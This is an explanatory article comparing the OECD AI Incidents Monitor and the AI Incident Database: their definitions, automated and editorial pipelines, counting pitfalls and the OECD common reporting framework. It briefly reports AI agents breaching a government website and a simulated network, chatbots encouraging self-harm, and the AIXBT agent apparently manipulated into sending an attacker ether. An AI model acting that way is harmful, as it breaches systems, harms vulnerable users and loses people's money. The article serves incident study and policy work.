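# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the common framework for reporting AI incidents

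## What counts as an AI incident or an AI hazard

Loosely defined, an AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. Several organisations keep public records of these events so that developers and regulators can learn from them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which detects events automatically in the news, and has also published a common format for reporting incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the older AI Incident Database (AIID), in which human editors review reports that people submit. Both organisations have to decide which events to include, and they use different criteria.

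The OECD is a Paris-based intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It does not make laws for its members, and much of its influence comes from shared statistics, recommendations and definitions that governments use in their own rules. The wording of an OECD definition therefore matters more than the wording of an ordinary research paper.

AI incident records are modeled on those in aviation. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* attributes the safety of commercial flying partly to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents, and reports an 81-fold drop in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Better equipment and training also account for much of that drop, but the archive helped engineers see what to improve. Product safety has a similar system, in which government authorities publish recall notices for faulty products and the OECD collects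 them in a global portal where officials elsewhere can look them up.

AI had no such archive until recently. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has collected reports since 2018 (AI Incident Database, *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*, 2024) and opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 of them (Partnership on AI, *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*). The OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. That October, it published a survey of how other fields define an incident, and in the same week the OECD announced the first release of AIM, a beta version. The OECD published its definitions in May 2024 and the common reporting framework in early 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the 2024 definitions word for word, so they still apply.

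### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
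- (c) violations of human rights, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard covers the same harms as that of an AI incident, but requires only that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" one of them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions.

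Three further terms grade the events by severity.

| How bad | The harm has happened | The harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm on the list | AI incident | AI hazard |
| A death, or serious harm of another listed kind | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disruption of a community or society that may exceed its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. Serious hazards are likewise a subset of hazards. Disruption to critical infrastructure makes an incident serious only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a week-long power cut that engineers then repair would not qualify on that ground, though it might qualify because of the deaths or damage it caused.

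Perset and Aranda's clarifications widen the four classes a good deal. "Use" includes uses that the maker never intended, as well as misuse, deliberate or not. A fraudster's deepfake (a fabricated recording or image of a real person) therefore counts even if the software worked as designed. Harm to health under (a) includes psychological harm. Class (c) includes breaches of authors' rights, damage to a person's reputation, and disinformation and hate speech, which count as breaches of fundamental rights. Class (d) includes financial loss, damage to a company's reputation, and breaches of industrial property rights, such as patents.

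Harm to elections falls under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure and under (d), as harm to communities, in other countries. Two governments could therefore correctly classify the same faked video of a candidate under different categories.

The definitions include the phrase "series of events" so that many minor incidents can together amount to a serious one, and likewise for hazards. This matters more for AI than for aircraft, since a biased screening tool may harm each applicant too little for anyone to report it, yet do large harm to the applicants as a group.

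The four classes of harm cover almost any setback that someone can trace to AI, and the definition sets no minimum size of harm. It limits incidents instead by requiring that harm occurred and that an AI system led to it.

### The AI Incident Database's definition

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the definition that the database's editors now use. An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system "is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

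"Alleged" lowers the burden of proof, since AIID editors record what public sources allege without ruling on whether it is true. Under the OECD's "leads to", read literally, someone has to establish that the AI system led to the harm. The OECD's experts considered the softer wording. A working draft in *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) includes "allegedly" in square brackets, which usually mark text still under negotiation, but the 2024 definition omits it.

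In practice, AIM does not follow the strict reading. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a lawsuit in which parents from eight US states allege that Google's Gemini tools harm their children's education and well-being. AIM uses language models to sort events, and the machine-written explanation for this entry refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)" and labels it an "incident". The two records therefore differ less than their definitions do, and readers who take the OECD's wording at face value will think there is more proof for AIM's incidents than there is.

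The OECD and the AIID also draw the line around incidents differently. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm happened, whereas the AIID also counts events that nearly caused harm. The AIID calls a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" an "issue", which editors file separately. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AIID added issues because its definition of an incident was "eventy" and it had a backlog of submissions that described risks without any event. An OECD hazard can therefore be an incident in the AIID, an issue, or neither.

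The OECD's experts began with four levels, including the near miss, an event in which circumstance rather than a safety measure prevented the harm. The AIID still uses a very similar test. The OECD's experts later merged near misses into hazards because, as Perset and colleagues report, they found it hard to determine objectively when a hazard had come close to causing an incident.

The OECD uses "incident" differently from aviation. In aviation, an accident involves death or substantial damage, and an incident is an event that only raised the risk of an accident. An OECD incident is therefore closer to an aviation accident, and most aviation incidents would be OECD hazards.

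### Four test cases

In June 2021, a bus-lane camera in Bath, England, photographed a woman on foot whose shirt had the word KNITTER on it. Her bag strap covered part of the word, and the system matched it to KN19 TER, the number plate of a van unconnected to her, according to The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* (2021). The van's owner, David Knight, lived 120 miles away. PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021) reports that he received a £90 fine, which the council agreed to cancel.

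The AIID lists this as an incident, and it passes the but-for test because there would have been no fine without the misreading. (The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* wrongly identifies the woman in the shirt as the person fined, although the title correctly refers to an unrelated person.) The case probably also qualifies under the OECD's wording, since (d) includes financial harm and "indirectly" covers the council's role between the camera and the fine. It is unclear whether a fine that the council withdrew is a harm or only a nuisance. If it is a nuisance, the event was a hazard. Perset and Aranda give no minimum level of harm that would settle this, but Atherton and McGregor require an adverse consequence that goes beyond ordinary friction. They accept an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that somebody later had to correct, and a wrongful fine seems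 at least as bad.

Perset and colleagues illustrate their early draft with self-driving cars. Cars on sale with a known defect were a hazard, a car that failed to stop at a junction but hit nobody was a near miss, and a car that caused harm was an incident. Under the 2024 definitions, the defective cars and the failure to stop are both hazards. The AIID can count the failure to stop as an incident if something independent of the system prevented the harm. Its editors include a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually leave out one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its built-in safeguard worked.

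That rule works for robots but less well for the car. If the junction was empty, it is unclear whether the absence of traffic was an outside factor that averted a crash or whether there was never a crash to avert. This problem led the OECD's experts to give up the category, and the AIID's test reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The definitions differ on whether training on copyrighted work before release can count as an incident. The OECD's definition covers the development of a system, and Perset and Aranda give the example that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before anyone deploys the model. If it does, it is an incident under (c). That depends on national law, so the same training run could be an incident in one country and lawful in another, and nobody may know which until a court rules.

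Atherton and McGregor presume the opposite and exclude stories in which data is copied for an AI system that plays no other part. They require the system to help produce the harm, and it may not exist yet when the data is copied. But if the finished model later reproduced an author's book for its users, its output would contribute to the harm and editors could open a record.

Another AIM entry of 1 December 2026 concerns a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could set off a worldwide collapse in asset values, with losses of up to $500 trillion. AIM labels this a hazard, giving as its reason that the article outlines a "credible risk scenario" and no harm has yet occurred. AIM's summary in the same entry describes the scenario as speculative.

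The 2024 paper gives the hazard label some support, since it clarifies that AI-related risks count as hazards if they could lead to incidents. The label is still a strange fit. A hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction could cause harm, and the only event that day was the publication of a prediction. If the circumstance is the rapid progress of AI itself, the hazard exists every day, with or without an article about it. The AIID's editors by default exclude "thought experiments, forecasts, and speculative scenarios without an event". At most they might file such a warning as an issue, and even that is doubtful when it concerns no particular system.

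### What "indirectly" and "plausibly" leave open

Neither of the OECD's two key phrases sets a clear limit on what it covers. "Indirectly leads to" allows a causal chain of any length. One incident on AIM's list for 1 December 2026 is the loss of American farmland to data centres, along with water pollution and higher energy bills for farmers. These are real harms to property and the environment, and the development of AI does lead to them in some sense. But they come from construction and electricity demand, not from an AI system's output. By the same reasoning, harm from a mine that supplies metal for AI chips could count as an incident. The AIID's but-for test depends on what the system did, failed to do or had authority to do, so it would probably exclude the farmland case.

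According to Perset and colleagues, participants in the OECD's early workshops advised that causal chains may be hard to prove. The participants also said that reporters would need guidance on the difference between causing an incident, nearly causing one and contributing to one, which the 2024 paper does not provide.

The phrase "could plausibly lead to" sets no probability or time horizon and doesn't specify whose judgement counts. The OECD's 2023 survey suggested a stricter test for the upper tier, with "serious hazard" covering cases with a high probability of a serious incident, but the 2024 definition requires only plausibility. Taken literally, that makes Aschenbrenner's warning a *serious* hazard if it is a hazard at all, because the predicted loss is so large, and puts it in the same category as a fleet of cars with defective brakes. Other hazards on AIM that day included a stress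 test by the credit-rating agency Fitch, which had led to no downgrades, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit.

Some of this looseness is deliberate. Perset and Aranda want definitions that let countries exchange and compare reports while leaving each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address. They regard seriousness as heavily dependent on context. The 2023 survey argues that a severity scale is vague without numbers, but that adding them forces arbitrary choices that do not suit every country, because a threshold in US dollars means different things in rich and poor countries. Workshop participants also doubted that a short definition of "harm" could win broad agreement. The OECD therefore aimed for a common denominator that could serve both voluntary and compulsory schemes.

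The OECD definition leaves room for interpretation, which is a reasonable way to get dozens of governments to accept one text. As a result, two countries can both adopt the definition in good faith and count different things.

### The dispute over definitions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, more than a year after the OECD published *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The paper uses its own definition, which counts near misses as incidents.

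*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) groups competing definitions by whether they require harm to have occurred. Most definitions written for policy, including the OECD's and the European Union's, do. Others do not, including one in a 2025 report by Dixon and Frase, which the paper cites, that builds on the OECD's definition but counts near misses as incidents. The AIAAIC Repository, a third public record, accepts events that only potentially cause harm but requires them to be "sudden", which seems to exclude the slowly accumulating harms that the OECD deliberately included.

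The argument for counting near misses is that luck often decides whether a failure hurts anyone, and the failure is equally instructive either way. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The argument against is that a legal definition determines what companies must report, and a duty that depends on how close something came to happening is hard to comply with and enforce. Sidhu and colleagues think that rival schemes for classifying incidents can usefully coexist, but that rival definitions create real friction because obligations depend on them.

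The disagreement is partly about labels. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, so someone who reads AIM's incidents and hazards together will find both. But the hazard category also includes forecasts, stress tests and launch plans, and nothing in the definition separates these from near misses. Marking near misses within the category would recover most of what the AIID's definition captures, but it would also bring back the judgement that the OECD's experts wanted to avoid.

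Even with agreement on near misses, it would be unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads over many people or deployments. If the Bath camera had misread a dozen shirts, the OECD's phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" would allow a count of one incident or twelve. The AIID partly addresses this with the "variant", a separate event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm, although its editors may still open a new incident when a merged record would hide something important. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, even with the OECD's standard definitions available, there is no agreement on how to analyse incident data or compare it over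 time.

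## What the two public records measure

By 6 December 2026, the OECD's AIM held about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The AIID opened to the public three years before AIM, but its numbering had reached 1,697 by late September. Hazards account for part of the gap. According to figures from Mengesha and colleagues, they made up 37% of AIM's entries in spring 2026, but AIM still had six times as many incidents as the AIID. Most of the difference comes from how the two records collect their material. Software adds entries to AIM from each day's news, while the AIID relies on people to submit reports and a very small staff to edit them.

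### How AIM turns news into entries

AIM starts from the output of Event Registry, a news platform that groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags each event with concepts. AIM receives only the events with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. If a newspaper reports a wrongful benefits decision without mentioning that an algorithm made it, the story will probably never reach AIM.

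The OECD's methodology page gives Event Registry's volume as over 150,000 articles a day, but the OECD's announcement of AIM gave it as 150,000 sources and over a million stories a day. One of the two probably contains a mix-up between sources and articles. About 1,000 AI events a day reach AIM.

Two language models then sort these events. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. GPT-4o, a larger model, labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. It does not process the discarded events, so AIM can miss a real incident if its summary is vague.

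Next, the models classify every article in the event from its text, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, AIM has labelled an event with three articles an incident. The models then classify two of the articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

The vote corrects mistakes that come from a bad summary, but it can also misclassify an event because of how articles covered it. If one article reports that a delivery robot injured a child and two others discuss whether such robots are safe, the vote classifies the event as a hazard, two to one, despite the injury.

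Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and metadata, which include the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles by different outlets. AIM picks them by each outlet's rank in its own country so that large American papers don't crowd out other outlets. The model does this only once, when the entry is published, so later corrections don't change the summary.

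The last step checks for duplicates. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 for texts with similar meanings. It retrieves the ten closest existing entries, and o3-mini determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The dates on AIM's front page fit this schedule. The newest entry was two days old on 12 November 2026 and one day old on 6 December.

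Some of this description is out of date. The OECD had the same text online in September 2025, and the three models it names are now far behind the best available. The text describes three labels, but AIM's explanations for its recent entries also list "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use" as rejected options, so the OECD has evidently changed the classifier since.

The text also gives two different volumes, about 10 entries a day and about 30. AIM grew by 725 entries in the 24 days to 6 December 2026, or about 30 a day. The lower figure fits 2025, when AIM was adding about 330 entries a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

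### AIM's errors

The duplicate search sometimes lists one event twice and sometimes merges separate events into one entry. On 4 December 2026, the OECD listed "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off" as separate hazards, though both describe the same fall in price below $50,000. The next day, a single entry combined a Samsung robot, Chinese draft rules on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese arms company's military robots. On 1 December, the OECD made both errors with a cyberattack on the Canadian government, giving it an entry of its own and also merging it with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

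Follow-up stories cause more trouble. An entry dated 10 November 2026 reports that Australia will create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website. The breach happened in June, but AIM labels the November announcement an incident. AIM also creates entries for trend stories. *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), added at the end of that year, covers the year's deepfakes, many of which presumably had entries already.

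AIM also misapplies the OECD's definitions. It classes five of the eight entries dated 5 December 2026 as hazards: a speech by the head of MI6, a warning from the investor Jaan Tallinn, a security assessment of two AI companies, a fund for better cryptography, and the robot round-up. None is a near miss. In a near miss that day, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated photos. This should be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but AIM classes it as an incident, even though its own explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted".

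Mengesha and colleagues measured how much these errors matter for one kind of harm. They searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. They then removed duplicates and what they call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern rather than a particular event. This left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so the nearly tenfold rise in raw entries rested on four cases. This topic gets an unusual amount of repeat coverage, so the ratio of entries to cases will be lower for other topics.

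### How the AIID works

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and is now its executive director. The database lists a three-member voting board and two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. Much of its support comes from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, whose engineers work on the site. The rest comes from sponsors, grants and donations. McGregor also helped start the Digital Safety Research Institute.

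Anyone can submit a report and is encouraged to do so even if they doubt that the event qualifies. An editor then decides whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Most submissions are news articles, but Mengesha and colleagues also found academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Most contributors send in events they happen to read about, though a few use keyword alerts or machine translation to look for cases.

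Outside groups have contributed taxonomies, or sets of categories for describing incidents. One comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Another, by Nikiforos Pittaras, sorts incidents by the system's goal, its method and how it failed.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends heavily on one contributor, Atherton. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 934 of them anonymous and the rest from 123 named contributors. The database's leaderboard shows the same anonymous total, so the two counts must date from about the same time. The leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336 reports, 57% of all submissions. Atherton also contributed 902 new incidents, about three-fifths of the 1,460 that the database then held.

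This arrangement avoids most of AIM's mistakes, since an editor who has read the earlier reports will recognise a follow-up story. The AIID's main weakness is speed. Its incident numbers rose by 109 between February and April 2026, and AIM now adds that many in four days. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes reducing the editors' work with software that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to, while leaving the decision to them.

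Entries also arrive late. In September 2026, the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed a newly added case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Local news had reported the case in October 2022.

The entries also differ in how much they cover. That Kansas lieutenant has one incident number, and a Californian officer who did much the same has another. *Incident 963* covers 258 complaints to Google about AI-generated terrorist material and 86 about child abuse material made with its Gemini model. The AIID's editors had little choice but to group them, because Google disclosed only totals. But someone who counts rows will give those 344 complaints the same weight as one officer's case.

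### What the counts show

The OECD's main analysis of AIM's data is *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). It sorts AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares rise, some decline, and others come and go.

The shares in this analysis add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall even when its number of entries increases. If self-driving cars account for 20 entries out of 100 in one year and 30 out of 300 in the next, their share falls from 20% to 10% despite the 10 additional entries. A declining share therefore doesn't show that a problem is going away.

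The AIID's records have also shifted toward synthetic media. TIME reported in January 2026 that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often cited before 2023, and that incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously, above all for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025. A loss of press interest seems at least as likely an explanation as a decline in biased systems, which would be surprising when companies and governments were adopting more AI systems.

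According to AIM's front page, incidents are getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Both can be true. Suppose newspapers cover 10,000 AI events one year, including 500 incidents or hazards, and 20,000 the next, including 800. The number of entries would rise by 60%, while their share would fall from 5% to 4%.

AIM's developers described the share as stable in January 2026, and the difference may only reflect the period they looked at. The OECD's published volumes are another reason to doubt that the share has fallen. Ten entries from 1,000 AI events a day is a share of 1%. AIM now adds 30 entries a day, so the share has fallen since then only if AIM now receives more than 3,000 AI events a day. That is quite possible given how much AI news there is in 2026, but the OECD still gives the old figure of 1,000.

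Even a reliable share would be hard to interpret. Dividing by all AI news corrects for the press's general interest in AI, but a month with many product launches would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm.

### Why neither count is a rate of harm

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. Written as a formula, the number of recorded harms is

*N = E × h × r*

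where *E* is exposure (how much people use the systems), *h* is the harm per unit of use, and *r* is the fraction of harms that someone reports and the database picks up. If use triples, harm per use halves and the reported fraction doubles, *N* triples, even though each use has become safer. With AIM, duplicates add a fourth factor.

The fraction of harms reported is small and varies widely between kinds of harm. A harm has to pass six filters to enter a public database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass that record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If half of all harms of some kind passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. If 80% passed each filter, about one in four would, so a moderate difference at each filter would make the final share about 17 times as large.

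The harms with that advantage are sudden and dramatic, and occur in English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No individual applicant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

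Studies that use the databases report similar gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, warns that media-based records over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. It found that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce an event that anyone could report. None of the records contained a child's own account.

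It is hard to tell which languages AIM covers. In September 2026, the language filter on the OECD's search page listed only Arabic, English, French and German. AIM seems to cover more languages than these, because its entries include local stories from Korea, Hungary and Vietnam, and one explanation of a Chinese case includes the Chinese slang for insider trading.

Biases matter less for trends if they stay constant. A database that catches 1% of harms every year will still show correctly whether harms are rising. But attention to AI changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID data to build an index for insurers, describes two opposing effects. More public interest in AI brings more reports, which makes incidents appear to grow with use. As AI becomes routine, each incident becomes less newsworthy and more incidents go unreported. Nobody knows which effect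 is stronger in a given year.

Changes in method also make AIM's counts harder to compare over time. Before November 2024, the OECD used older machine-learning techniques to select entries. It says it is still reclassifying those entries with the new method. Until it finishes, any jump between 2024 and 2025 might come from the change in classifier, including the rise from 8 to 77 in the self-harm search.

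In the AIID, the equivalent is an editor's decision about where to look. According to the AI Incident Database's round-up for February to April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches in those months of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. The searches make the record more complete, but a chart of incidents by country would show a surge in the region caused by Atherton's searching.

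### Replies and proposed remedies

AIM's front page describes it as an "automated media discourse monitor", still in beta, and the OECD says it does not check the articles. Nor does the OECD claim that AIM measures how often AI causes harm. Its overview page, *AI Incidents*, says the incidents that reach the media and academic publications are "likely to be only a small subset". AIM works reasonably well as a monitor of what the press reports about AI risk, and its duplicates and wrong labels matter less for that purpose than they would in a count of harms.

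News also has some value as evidence in its own right. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) argues that risk assessments tend to focus on the technology, and that news coverage can add more of the social setting in which harm arises. The paper studies how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning.

For people who want a rate, Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, which has long worked with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. Analysts first define the question by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls. Two more categories cover falling exposure, and analysts can declare a question unclassifiable.

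In the worked case, Americans had an estimated 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 in which they sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by a factor of 1.7, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so the problem is classed as "mitigating". A simulation that allows for uncertainty gives that classification a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

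The result depends on OpenAI's tests more than those percentages suggest. Mengesha and colleagues get the harm figures by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses. They infer that share from OpenAI's published tests and apply it to every company's chatbots, so the fall in the rate is the improvement that OpenAI reported. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although one is calculated from the other.

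Still, the databases can contribute little to a question like this. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident records as a lower bound on harm, and the cleaned AIM data for 2025 gives a bound of four people harmed, compared with an estimate of 4 million bad conversations. For harms this private, they recommend surveys and data from the companies. Their method also has trouble with deliberate misuse, because attackers do not announce their failures. Neither cyberattacks nor deepfake scams could be classified.

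Epidemiologists use capture–recapture to estimate a total from the overlap between two lists, but applying it to AIM and the AIID would give too low a number. Suppose AIM had 200 incidents of some kind, the AIID had 50, and 25 appeared in both. AIM would then contain half of the AIID's cases, and if it contained half of all cases, the true total would be about 400. However, both databases draw on much the same news, so a story prominent enough for one is likely to be in the other, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. Harms that no journalist covers would be missing from both.

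## What a common incident report contains

The OECD's common reporting framework lists 29 items of information that any incident reporting form could use. Harms that no journalist covers usually reach a public record only if someone reports them directly, and those reports are hard to compare if every country designs its own form. Perset and colleagues, who wrote the framework, wanted countries to agree on the list before building their reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be slow and expensive.

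### How the OECD chose the 29 items

The OECD drew candidate criteria from four sources: its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems (37 criteria), the two taxonomies used in the AIID (70 and 18), its product recalls portal (16), and AIM (27). These add up to 168, but Perset and colleagues count only 88 candidates, presumably because they merged overlapping criteria.

They then selected from the 88 criteria in two steps. First, they kept any criterion that appeared in at least three of the four sources, which gave 10 "recurrent" criteria, including the country, the industry and the people affected. Then they added 19 "complementary" criteria to fill gaps, such as details about the person submitting the report. The second step was a matter of judgement, so about two-thirds of the list rests on what the OECD's experts thought was essential. The paper does not explain the individual choices.

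| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country, submitter |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type and amount of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model, usage rights |
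| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

The OECD cut the technical criteria most. It kept only 4 of the 25 about data and models, but 9 of the 14 about metadata. This makes sense for a form that anyone should be able to complete, since someone denied a loan by a bank's algorithm will know nothing about its training data. But the form gives engineers little information for finding technical causes that incidents share. On training data, for example, it has one checkbox and space for a short explanation.

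### The seven mandatory items

Only seven items are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional. Someone could therefore submit a valid report that an AI hiring tool had rejected older applicants, and leave out the employer, the product, the country and the year. If two people did so, readers could tell whether they meant the same event only if the descriptions or supporting material gave more detail. AIM already has trouble with duplicates, even though it has dates.

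Perset and colleagues kept the core short because they want reporting to be simple and open to anyone. Submitters who know more can fill in the optional items, and staff of the company involved can describe what it did to stop or limit the harm. An authority can also make further items mandatory. A regulator that collects reports from developers, for example, would presumably require the developer's name and the date. But if countries add different items, only the original seven are certain to appear in every country's reports.

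Submitters describe the AI system's relation to the incident by choosing one or more of six standard answers. Three cover direct involvement: the system was the main cause, it contributed, or it failed to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions. The other three cover indirect involvement: one is for overreliance and intentional misuse, one for human error, and one for a system that works as intended but breaks the law. These categories provide some of the guidance on causation that the OECD's 2024 definitions lacked.

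A report's answer about cause and effect is only the submitter's opinion. *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, a proposal to turn the framework into an international standard that the British Standards Institution put out for comment, leaves proof to the appropriate authority.

### Filling in the form for AIXBT

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025, an attacker reportedly gained unauthorised access and led it to transfer 55.5 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200. A member of the public who had read the news could fill in the mandatory items like this:

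| Mandatory item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | AI trading agent transfers 55.5 ETH to an attacker |
| Description | An attacker gained unauthorised access to AIXBT on 18 March 2025, and the agent sent them about $106,200 in ether |
| Relation to the AI system | Overreliance and intentional misuse; possibly contributing factor |
| Submitter | Name and email; no connection to the company, but some knowledge of the incident |
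| Supporting material | Link to a news report |
| Severity | Incident |
| Harm type | Economic/property; reputational |

The third answer is the hardest to get right. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer says that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", but the reporter thought that the attacker had probably deceived the agent. They disagree, in effect, about whether the agent's own failure contributed to the loss or the agent was little more than the attacker's tool. An outsider cannot settle this, and The Block had no detailed technical account of the attack.

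Severity is also uncertain. Without a threshold in money, a submitter could reasonably choose either "incident" or "serious incident".

The submitter could use the optional items to give the date, the amount lost and the steps that the maintainer's team took afterwards, which included moving to new servers and replacing keys. It is not obvious which country to enter, because the money moved between cryptocurrency wallets and the people behind the project use pseudonyms, and this is a good reason to leave that item optional.

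The form has a single text box for the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. The AI Incident Database lists one party as AIXBT's alleged developer and another as its deployer, but a submitter who typed only the two names into this form would not record which was which. This distinction matters when a law gives developers and deployers different duties.

Record keepers can also disagree about who was harmed. AIM's entry *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) lists only "business" as affected, while the AI Incident Database lists users and investors. Investors seem to belong on AIM's list, because AIXBT's own token fell by more than 21% on the day of the hack, according to The Block, and AIM's explanation includes the fall in price as part of the harm.

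Even so, the completed form is a reasonable record of what happened and what it cost. A regulator could use it to count thefts from AI agents.

### The objection about security incidents

The form is much less useful to someone who runs a similar agent and wants to prevent the next theft. Kathrin Grosse, an AI security researcher, and Sean McGregor of the AIID raise this objection in the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, using AIXBT as one example. The framework has no items for how easily another attacker could do the same thing, how many people already know about the weakness, or whether other products share the faulty component, all of which security teams need to know.

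Those facts help a security team decide how much to publish. A public warning mostly helps defenders if attackers already know about a weakness, but could help attackers more than defenders if very few people know. Security teams therefore usually keep a little-known weakness secret until the maker has fixed it. For this reason, Grosse and McGregor want controlled disclosure as well as extra fields.

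The framework includes an optional item for "steps to reproduce the incident." In a case like AIXBT's, a full answer would be instructions for another theft, and none of the 29 items lets the submitter limit who can read it. An authority could withhold the answer from the public, but the framework leaves that decision to whoever runs the form.

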